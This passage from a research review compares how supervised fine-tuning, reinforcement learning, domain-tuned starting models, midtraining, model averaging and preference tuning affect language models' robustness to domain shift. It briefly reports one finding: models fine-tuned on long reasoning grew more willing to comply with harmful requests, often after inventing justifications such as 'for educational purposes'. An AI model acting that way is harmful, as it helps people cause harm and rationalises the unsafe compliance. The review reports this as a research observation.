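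Several later studies argue that the comparison was unfair to supervised fine-tuning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions because these were identical in every training example. To test this, they told a model to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 but graded it as if the correct answers were still "up", "down", "left" and "right". It scored about as well as it had on the original task, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was following the old instructions.

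Varying the training instructions fixed this problem. When each training example used different words for the four moves, the models could follow new words in the test and lost little on the original task. For harder puzzles, they also needed examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. Even without these changes, the base model made some difference. In the card game, Qwen2.5-7B kept some ability to follow new rules, while Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all of it.

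The length of training can also affect the conclusion. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass over the data, the models were much better at mathematics but had improved little or not at all elsewhere, which is the usual result. Over eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell and then rose above their starting level. Someone who stopped during the dip would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning does not generalise. Only a much more aggressive schedule, with a high learning rate that never fell, caused broad losses at the end of training.

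They also compared four training sets on three base models. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, followed by GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 / 44.1 | 29.1 / 39.7 | 17.6 / 20.9 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 55.1 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 | 26.0 / 41.4 |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 40.3 / 48.3 | 31.8 / 45.1 | 17.9 / 35.7 |
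| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 20.4 / 38.4 | 7.9 / 37.2 | 3.9 / 29.3 |
| Number game, long reasoning | 43.8 / 53.0 | 32.8 / 41.6 | 22.1 / 25.3 |

These scores let us estimate how much the base model and the data each contribute. Among the twelve fine-tuned models, the base model accounts for 43% of the variation in programming scores and the data for 52%. In science, the figures are 54% and 35%. If we subtract each base model's own score to isolate the change from fine-tuning, the base model's share falls to 5% in programming and 22% in science, while the data's share rises to 89% and 59%. So the initialisation largely sets a model's starting score, and the data largely determine whether fine-tuning raises or lowers it.

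These shares are rough because they come from three base models with one run per cell. One of the datasets was included because its solutions were poor, and a more uniform choice of data would have made the base model look more important.

Ren and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to benefit from long reasoning. In their experiments, the smaller Qwen models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits, such as checking a result. The comparison across model families fits this conclusion less neatly, because InternLM started with the lowest science score, 20.9% on GPQA, and gained the most. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and part of InternLM's gain is probably just learning to give an answer in the required form.

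Some results improved with longer training, but the models trained on long reasoning became more willing to comply with harmful requests, often after generating a justification such as "for educational purposes". This increase was much smaller when the training data omitted the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also differ in the amount and source of their data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, but it used eight attempts at each problem, while the usual supervised comparison gives the model one correct solution.

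Supervised fine-tuning closed most of the gap with reinforcement learning when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest, perhaps because a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. Supervised fine-tuning outperformed reinforcement learning when 90% of its solutions came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from the larger Qwen3-14B.

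This shows that a model trained to copy answers can generalise well, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The best solutions came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues likewise took their written-out reasoning from such a model. In both studies, supervised fine-tuning may have passed on what the earlier model learned through reinforcement learning.

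Some of the original failures may also have been failures of format. In one of Hou and colleagues' comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B's solutions lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 9.2 to 1.1. Most of the test's questions have ten options, so guessing would score far higher than 1.1. The model had probably stopped giving answers that the marking program could read. This is still a failure for someone who needs working software, but it is much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

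### Does it help to stay close to the base model?

These methods may all preserve robustness by keeping the model close to where it began. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which it was already likely to produce, so the model may need to change less. Lin and colleagues cite two studies, by Huan and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its base than supervised fine-tuning does. Training the head first and averaging the weights also keep a model close to its starting point.

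Hou and colleagues' data provide some support. With one solution per problem, training on solutions from a model derived from the base led to better general reasoning than training on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. But a mixture of the two did better than either, so the most familiar data were not the best.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, tested the idea at the level of single words. Their method gives each word (strictly, each token) in the training answers a weight equal to the probability that the frozen pre-trained model assigned to it:

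loss = −Σ p₀(yₜ) · ln p(yₜ)

where p₀ is the pre-trained model's probability for the word yₜ and p is the current model's. Words that the pre-trained model found implausible therefore have little influence. On medical questions, Llama-2-7B scored 31.4 before fine-tuning, 33.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.8 with this weighting. The weights had to come from the untouched model. Even a brief round of fine-tuning on 2,000 examples made its probabilities noticeably less useful.

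Wang and colleagues also trained only on the half of the words that the pre-trained model found least likely. The score was 35.7, almost the same as with the weighting. Training only on the most likely half gave 30.6, which is worse than no fine-tuning. If closeness were all that mattered, the most likely words should have been the safer choice. They warn that their weighting can suppress rare words that a specialised subject requires.

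Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. A mild constraint that kept the fine-tuned model near its base helped it follow new instructions, but less than varying the instructions did. The constraint also slightly lowered scores on the original task and on harder puzzles. In Li and colleagues' experiments, linear probing, which leaves every feature unchanged, came last.

Staying close to the pre-trained model therefore seems to help mainly when that model already does well on the target and the fine-tuning data don't reinforce that ability, as with CLIP on sketches and Llama with "left" and "right". If the firm's pre-trained model can already judge airline reviews from a prompt, a cautious method makes sense. If it can't, staying close to it will preserve little of value, and the firm would do better to vary its training data or choose another starting point.

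## Starting from a model tuned to another domain

The firm could take a model that someone has already trained further on unlabelled book reviews, airline reviews or medical papers, and fine-tune it on its own labelled book reviews. The four views lead to different predictions about these starting points. Few of their supporters discuss such models, so the predictions in this table extend their arguments.

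| View | Tuned to the source (books) | Tuned to the target (airlines) | Tuned to a third domain (medical papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pre-trained weights decide | Helps on airlines only if it improves features that both kinds of review need | More accurate on airlines, even at equal accuracy on books | Less accurate on airlines if medical text has displaced useful features |
| Source performance predicts the rest | Gains on both, along the usual line | Gains on airlines only as far as it gains on books | Loses on both, along the usual line |
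| The kind of shift matters | Little help with unfamiliar inputs | Helps with luggage complaints, but not with biases in the book data | Little help, unless medical papers share relevant content with airline reviews |
| Fine-tuning decides | Little lasting difference from the general model | Helps if fine-tuning is light, less if it changes the weights a lot | Little harm if the firm has plenty of labelled reviews |

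Testing these predictions fully would require each model's accuracy on both books and airlines, as in the invented comparison of three starting points, and the same scores for the general model. Most studies report only some of these scores. Many fine-tune and test within one domain, which shows how the starting model affects in-domain performance but not how it affects performance after a shift.

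### Further training on text, tested within one domain

Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on each of four corpora: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned the models on eight classification tasks, two from each domain. A model tuned to the task's own domain might do better only because it has had more training, so they also began each task from a model tuned to an irrelevant domain, such as the biomedical model for the review tasks. The scores are F1, averaged over five seeds.

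| Task | General RoBERTa | Tuned to the task's domain | Tuned to an irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
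| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Starting from a model tuned to relevant text raised the average from 81.3 to 84.0, and more than half of this gain came from the citation task. This model beat one tuned to irrelevant text on every task, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

Gururangan and colleagues also conclude that first tuning a model on irrelevant text usually does harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Models tuned this way averaged 80.1 across eight tasks, about a point below general RoBERTa. All of that loss comes from the partisan news task, which has only 65 test examples. On the other seven tasks, these models averaged 0.2 points above general RoBERTa.

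Domain labels such as "reviews" or "biomedicine" are a poor guide to which starting model will help. A model tuned to news did about as well as general RoBERTa on both review tasks, perhaps because newspapers print reviews too. Further training on text from the medical abstracts task lowered the score on chemical–protein relations to 80.4, although both datasets are biomedical.

These scores are all in-domain. They suggest that starting from a model tuned on books would make the firm's classifier slightly better on book reviews, but they do not measure how much of that gain would carry over to airlines.

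Hong, Ajith and colleagues (2022), in *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science*, found smaller and less consistent benefits. They compared 14 BERT models on 12 scientific tasks, again fine-tuning and testing on the same dataset. Some models had been trained on general text, others on one field such as biomedicine or materials science, and others on papers from many fields. Biomedicine was the only field in which the field's own model consistently led by more than one point.

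A model trained on text from a neighbouring field often did nearly as well as one trained on text from the target field. The standard BERT scored 78.5 at finding materials science terms in text, and a model trained on materials science papers scored 83.4. But PubMedBERT, trained on biomedical papers, scored 82.6, and the larger general BERT scored 82.2, so most of the gain did not require materials science text.

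Starting from a specialised model could also give much worse results. On ScienceExam, a dataset that covers several fields, PubMedBERT scored 69.7, almost nine points below standard BERT. BioBERT, whose corpus combined biomedical papers with Wikipedia and books, scored 78.6, no lower than standard BERT. The general text in BioBERT's corpus may explain the difference, but PubMedBERT also ignores capital letters, which could matter for a task that involves finding names. PubMedBERT was trained on no general text, so it is not strictly a general model that was later tuned to another domain.

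Hong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can fill gaps in what a model learned from its pre-training corpus. This fits the view that fine-tuning, rather than the initialisation, determines performance, at least in-domain. Oh and Gobet's results on new psychology experiments showed that this may not hold after a distribution shift.

### From medical text back to general text

Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, measured cross-domain performance directly. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) further on biomedical abstracts and hospital notes. They then fine-tuned the models on medical data and tested them on general data for the same task. For question answering, they fine-tuned on questions about medical records and tested on SQuAD, and for natural language inference, they fine-tuned on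 medical sentence pairs and tested on SNLI. The initialisation was therefore tuned to the source domain, while the target data resembled the models' original training text.

They suspected that ordinary further training makes a model lose some of what it learned from general text, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, rehearsal, mixes a little general text into the medical training:

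loss = medical loss + λ · general loss

Another, elastic weight consolidation, needs general text only at the start, to estimate which weights matter most for it. It then penalises changes to those weights:

loss = medical loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the loss on general text depends on that weight. A weight with a high Fᵢ can move only if the change greatly reduces the loss on the medical text. A simpler version, the equal penalty, sets every Fᵢ to 1. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores for question answering and its accuracy for inference.

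| Further training on medical text | Medical questions | SQuAD | Medical pairs | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 | 25.0 | 84.0 | 45.1 |
| Rehearsal | 80.7 | 30.1 | 85.4 | 51.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 80.8 | 33.1 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Equal penalty | 80.5 | 35.0 | 80.4 | 43.3 |

The four models scored within one point of each other on medical questions but were ten points apart on SQuAD. For sentence pairs, elastic weight consolidation did slightly worse than ordinary training on the source but six points better on the target. This is hard to reconcile with the view that source performance predicts performance elsewhere. All four models had the same architecture, original weights and medical corpus, so apart from chance variation between runs, the difference must come from how the further training changed the weights.

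Elastic weight consolidation helped BERT much less, adding only about one point on SQuAD and 1.6 on SNLI. Averaged over the three models, it raised the SQuAD score from 26.0 to 30.1 and SNLI accuracy from 40.8% to 44.0%. These scores are low, since guessing among SNLI's three answers would give about 33%. The methods reduced the damage, but the resulting models were still too weak to use on general text.

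Rongali and colleagues do not report cross-domain scores for models without medical tuning, so we cannot tell directly whether the tuning made the models less robust. RoBERTa with the equal penalty is a rough substitute for the untuned model, because the two had almost identical in-domain scores on both medical and general tasks. Compared with it, ordinary medical tuning lowered the SQuAD score by ten points but slightly raised the SNLI score.

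They also fine-tuned the medical models directly on the general datasets. This tests the effect of starting from an unrelated domain, but only on test data from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81.8 to 76.3 with the ordinary medical model as the start, but only to 81.4 with elastic weight consolidation. So fine-tuning on SQuAD's own training data did not erase the difference between the starting models.

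### A target-tuned start that did not help

A model tuned to airline reviews may not be the firm's best option. Ben-David and colleagues got better results by training BERT further on reviews from both domains, but they froze it afterwards, so the labelled book reviews could not change what it had learned from the airline reviews.

In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit can disappear when the model is then trained on source labels. They studied programs that score translation quality. One, COMET, starts from the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa and learns from human quality judgements, mostly of news and similar text. Another, BERTScore, compares the same pre-trained model's word vectors for a translation and a reference, without learning from any judgements.

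To test a new domain, Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. They trained XLM-RoBERTa further on text similar to the biomedical target, then built two metrics, BERTScore and COMET, on the updated model. XLM-RoBERTa became better at predicting biomedical text, and BERTScore agreed more closely with the experts, but COMET did not improve.

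COMET could still learn the new domain from labelled data. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to its training raised its rank correlation with the experts from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The architecture could therefore do better, and Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning on human judgements was the limiting factor.

This supports the view that fine-tuning determines robustness, but the results do not show robustness declining steadily as fine-tuning continues. A version of COMET was already weak on biomedical text after one pass over the first set of human judgements, with a correlation of 0.282. Eight further passes over a second, more detailed set lowered the correlation only to 0.270.

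The kind of shift may also explain the result. In the biomedical data, 66% of the errors concerned fluency and 18% accuracy, compared with 47% and 44% in the earlier data, and serious errors were more common in the biomedical data. Unlabelled papers can teach a model biomedical vocabulary, but not how experts weigh translation errors. Even 1,000 judgements provide some of that information. Similarly, airline-tuned weights might help the firm's model interpret "legroom" but not recognise that "totally unpredictable" is now a complaint.

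COMET remained the most accurate metric on biomedical text, ahead of BERTScore, even though it lost more of its advantage there.

### Mixing general and specialised text

Many developers now add a midtraining stage before fine-tuning, in which they train the model on a mix of specialised data and ordinary pre-training text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) compared midtraining with continued pre-training on specialised data alone.

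Small Pythia models were pre-trained on web text, with code or mathematics introduced during pre-training, and then fine-tuned on Python code or on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives losses for the 160-million-parameter model, averaged over five seeds. Lower is better, and the web-text columns show how well the model predicted general text after fine-tuning.

| Earlier training | Code task | Web text after code task | Mathematics task | Web text after mathematics task |
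|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Web text with 20% code or 12% mathematics | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Switch to specialised data alone | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixture gave the best result in every column. Switching to specialised data alone improved the code task but left the model worse at general text than if it had never trained on code in bulk. These figures measure in-domain performance and forgetting, not performance on a labelled task from a different domain, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness.

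The two runs differ in when code was introduced as well as in the mixture. One added code to the mixture after 12.6 billion tokens of pre-training, while the other switched to code alone after 83 billion. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that timing matters. A code share of 80% worked best when they introduced code early, but did clearly worse than 10% when they introduced it after 105 billion tokens. We therefore cannot credit the advantage of mixing to the general text alone. The amount of code does not explain it either, because the mixed run had less, about 23 billion tokens compared with about 45 billion if both runs used the full budget of 128 billion.

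Mixing in data from an unrelated domain had almost no effect. In the one-billion-parameter model, adding mathematics did not change the loss on the code task, while adding code reduced it by 0.286. The harm Rongali and colleagues found when starting from a model tuned to an irrelevant domain may therefore come from training too exclusively on that domain, not from including its text at all.

### Continued pre-training before reinforcement learning

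In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested continued pre-training on labelled tasks outside the source domain. They connected Qwen3 language models to networks that process DNA or RNA data. In the DNA task, a model had to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and the target test used molecular networks absent from the labelled data. In the RNA task, a model had to choose the most promising drug target for a disease. The labelled data covered four diseases, and the target test used a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma.

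Fesser and colleagues first trained some of their models on general biology text from the web. They then gave all the models supervised fine-tuning, and some of them reinforcement learning after that. The extra biology text improved performance at almost every stage, and they describe the gains as largest out of domain and after reinforcement learning.

The figures they report do not quite fit this description. For the smaller Qwen model on the DNA task, the out-of-domain gain is 0.2 after supervised fine-tuning but only 0.08 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. A gain of 0.2 would also be very large for a model that otherwise peaked at about 0.73 on the unseen networks. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size or the claim about which stage benefits most.

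The supervised stage also had a marked effect. The smaller model's in-domain accuracy rose from about 0.68 to 0.90 between the first and 16th passes over the DNA data. Its out-of-domain accuracy peaked after two to four passes and fell to about 0.68 by the 32nd. Reinforcement learning starting from a strong supervised checkpoint then raised out-of-domain accuracy by about 0.05.

When reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, it starts from a model already tuned to the task. Fesser and colleagues tried different ways to divide eight training passes between the two methods. One to three supervised passes followed by reinforcement learning generally gave the best out-of-domain results, and either method alone did worse. The supervised checkpoint helped most when it had learned the task without fitting the labelled examples too closely. Reinforcement learning takes more computation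 per pass, so this comparison does not show which division is best for a fixed amount of computation.

### Starting from a model fine-tuned on another dataset

The firm might instead start from a model already tuned on another task. For example, it could download a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI's sentence pairs, replace its head and fine-tune it on book reviews. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) investigated in *Where to start?* whether the first dataset has to resemble the second.

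One study fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of 22 English classification datasets, then used each resulting model as the starting point for fine-tuning on each of the 22. The gain from a starting point is its final accuracy minus the accuracy of general RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same dataset. About one in six starting points was better than general RoBERTa, and most were worse.

If a close match between datasets were the main cause of these gains, we could predict them only by considering each pair. Choshen and colleagues instead fitted a formula with no term for the match:

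predicted gain = (b + t) · t′

The number b depends only on the starting model, while t and t′ depend only on the target dataset. For a starting model with b = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 4 points on a sensitive dataset with t = 1 and t′ = 2, but only 0.2 points on an insensitive one with t = 1 and t′ = 0.1. A good starting model therefore helps on most datasets, but it helps far more on some than on others.

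With 22 starts and 22 targets, the formula uses 66 numbers to describe 484 gains. Its mean squared error was 4.2. When Choshen and colleagues shuffled the gains and refitted the formula, the error was 9.6, so having 66 adjustable numbers does not alone explain the good fit. Using only the start gave an error of 10.4 and using only the target gave 8.2, which suggests that both matter, the target perhaps somewhat more.

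An error of 4.2 still means a typical miss of about two points. Some of that is noise, but some could be a real effect of the match, since the average gains for groups of similar datasets show such an effect.

| Start fine-tuned on | Gain on general tasks | Gain on inference tasks | Gain on Twitter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | −0.37 | −2.68 | −0.54 |
| Inference tasks | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
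| Twitter tasks | −0.40 | −2.39 | 0.53 |

Models tuned on Twitter data were the best starting points for Twitter tasks, and models tuned on natural language inference were the best for inference tasks. But the inference models helped general tasks even more than inference tasks, so similarity between the tuning data and the target task cannot be the whole explanation. Choshen and colleagues regard the effect of similarity as real but less important than choosing a good starting model.

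They also offer a way to find a good starting model that takes little compute. They froze each candidate, trained a new head on MNLI and ranked the candidates by accuracy. Among 66 models downloaded from the internet, trying the top three on each dataset always came within 1.62 points of the best available starting model. Using only the top-ranked model was riskier and lost up to 12 points.

A model's score on its own dataset was much less informative about its value as a starting point. Choshen and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models on MNLI, and all scored between 86.5% and 87.5% on it. When the models were used as starting points for other tasks, their average scores ranged from 74.5 to 79 and did not correlate with their MNLI scores. Chance differences from one round of fine-tuning can therefore still affect a model after the next round.

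This study measures only in-domain performance, since each final model was trained and tested on the same dataset. Its results suggest that starting from an MNLI-tuned model could help the firm with book reviews, especially if the firm has few labels, because the gains shrank as the amount of labelled data grew. They do not show whether airline accuracy would rise too. It should if source performance predicts performance on other domains, but it might not if the starting model has also kept MNLI's misleading cues.

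### Averaging models from several starts

The firm might not have to choose a single task-tuned model to start from. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting from several and combining the results. Applied to the firm's problem, the method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune separate copies of one pre-trained model on different labelled datasets, or download copies that others have fine-tuned. Keep the original model as one of the starts.
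2. Train a new head for the review task on the frozen original model, and attach this head to every copy.
3. Fine-tune each copy on the book reviews.
4. Average the copies' weights to get a single model.

In the simplest version, every copy counts equally, so the final weights are (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ)/m. The models make different mistakes because they started from different weights, and averaging can reduce those mistakes. Averaging works only if the weights are compatible. This means that a model with weights between those of two others must be at least as accurate as we would expect from the accuracies of the two. Compatibility is more likely when all the models come from the same original model and start with the same head.

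Ramé and colleagues tested cross-domain performance only on images. They used DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets with several domains each, and repeatedly trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. The main methods differed in whether they started from task-tuned models and whether they averaged 20 runs or kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the source domains.

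| Method | Starting points | Final model | Average target accuracy | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | General only | Best run | 65.6 | 85.9 | 50.4 |
| Task-tuned starts | General and task-tuned | Best run | 65.6 | 89.0 | 46.7 |
| Model soup | General only | Average | 67.6 | 88.7 | 51.4 |
| Model ratatouille | General and task-tuned | Average | 68.1 | 89.5 | 51.8 |

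Most of the improvement came from averaging, which added two points even when every run started from the same initialisation. Using task-tuned initialisations added another half-point, but only with averaging.

That overall zero combines very different results on individual datasets. Without averaging, starting from a task-tuned model gained three points on PACS, which includes photographs, paintings and cartoons, and lost almost four on TerraIncognita, which contains photographs of wild animals. Ramé and colleagues attribute the loss to TerraIncognita being unlike any of the other datasets. Similarity therefore seems to have mattered more here than in Choshen and colleagues' in-domain experiments. Averaging removed most of the risk of picking an unsuitable starting model.

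Validation accuracy on the source was not a reliable way to choose either. In one experiment, Ramé and colleagues averaged models from two starts and varied the proportion that came from each. Accuracy on the source and target domains did not rise and fall together, and an even mixture did best on the target. Averaging also failed in some extreme cases, such as when one start was tuned to medical images and the target was TerraIncognita.

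### Earlier stages in preference tuning

Chatbot developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers and then train it on people's preferences between answers. Preference tuning therefore starts from the fine-tuned model, and the two stages can use data from different domains. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) varied the domain of the first stage while keeping the human preferences in the source domain.

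In their hardest test, the source domain was summaries of informal Reddit posts and the target domain was summaries of news articles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, using DPO for preference tuning, and had GPT-5-nano choose between each of its summaries and one written by a person. The table shows how often Llama's summary won.

| Supervised stage | Preference tuning | Win rate on Reddit (source) | Win rate on news (target) |
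|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | None | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit and news | None | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| News | None | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| News | Reddit | 67.8 | 56.8 |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | 91.9 | 65.6 |

After preference tuning, three of the models won about 90% of comparisons on Reddit. On news, the two that had also been trained on news summaries scored 7 to 10 points higher than the Reddit-only model. The starting model therefore affected performance on news in a way that the Reddit scores did not show, and the effect persisted through a stage of training that used only Reddit data.

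Starting from a model tuned only on news did not work as well. Preference tuning on Reddit barely improved that model on either domain, perhaps because it was a poor starting point for learning from Reddit preferences. Adding a round of supervised training on Reddit before preference tuning solved the problem. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this step brings the model closer to the source data.

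The order of the supervised stages also mattered. Training on news and then Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while training on Reddit and then news gave only 35.2%, even though the news training came last. Karouzos and colleagues think that the late switch made the model lose some of its skill at summarising. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because training on news alone gave 54.9%.

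For a milder shift, from engineering questions to cooking questions, the best start depended partly on the judge's instructions. With the standard instructions, the mixed start scored 58.8% on cooking after preference tuning and the source start scored 61.5%. When the judge was told to penalise answers in the style of the wrong community, the mixed start scored 60.9% and the source start 57.6%. A judge with general instructions may miss features that distinguish one domain from another.

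The largest gains came from synthetic preferences that ranked a stronger model's answers above the original ones. These answers might have helped just because they were good, so Karouzos and colleagues also generated some for the source domain, Reddit. With DPO, the synthetic Reddit data raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%, while synthetic news data raised it to 78.5%, so most of the benefit came from using the target domain. But the resulting model used the same phrases, such as "The article discusses", to summarise unrelated articles, and the judge did not penalise the repetition.

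### When the start has already met the target

Some of these models may have been trained on data from the target domain before fine-tuning. The next table shows where this could have happened and which studies measure cross-domain performance.

| Study | Performance measured | Earlier exposure to the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | In-domain | Intended, with possible overlap between Amazon reviews |
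| Hong and colleagues | In-domain | Intended for models from the task's own field |
| Rongali and colleagues | Cross-domain, and in-domain | Yes, general text from pre-training |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Cross-domain | Intended, through biomedical text |
| Liu and colleagues | In-domain loss, and loss on web text | Yes, in both cases |
| Fesser and colleagues | Cross-domain, and in-domain | Possible, through biology text from the web |
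| Choshen and colleagues | In-domain | Only through similar datasets |
| Ramé and colleagues | Cross-domain, images only | Likely for some styles of image |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Cross-domain, and in-domain | Intended for the mixed and target starts |

The models in Rongali and colleagues' experiments were trained on Wikipedia text before medical notes, and rehearsal used more Wikipedia text. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so the better SQuAD scores show that a model can keep its ability in a familiar domain, but they don't show that it performs better in new ones.

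Fesser and colleagues split their labelled examples by molecular network or disease, but general biology text may well discuss the same networks and diseases. If the text used for continued pre-training covered hepatoblastoma, for example, the model could use that knowledge in the test. This would help a biologist, but it would not show that the model reasons better about diseases absent from all its training data.

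An image model can be exposed to a test domain's style before the final stage of training. In some tests, Ramé and colleagues held out the artistic images in OfficeHome, one of the DomainBed datasets. Some of the models they started from had already trained on DomainNet, which contains paintings and clip art, so the held-out domain was not entirely new to them.

The content of the earlier training stage also matters. Unlabelled target text can teach a model vocabulary and style. If that text includes the test examples themselves, the model may do better on them than on other texts from the same domain. Labelled answers provide still more information. Karouzos and colleagues' target starts were trained on news articles together with their summaries, which gave them much more help than the articles alone would have. In Liu and colleagues' study, the mathematics mixture included worked solutions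 from other collections, which may overlap with the problems in GSM8K.

Overlap between the training data and the test set is less of a concern when starting from a model tuned to the target domain doesn't help. If XLM-RoBERTa's further training included any of the biomedical test text, that should have favoured COMET, but COMET did not improve.

The firm can check for overlap by searching the tuning corpus for long runs of words from its test reviews. It could also tune on older airline reviews and test on newer ones. To find out whether this initialisation has made the model more robust in general, it would need to test on a domain in neither the tuning corpus nor the labelled data, such as hotel reviews, and compare the result with that of a general model with similar accuracy on books.
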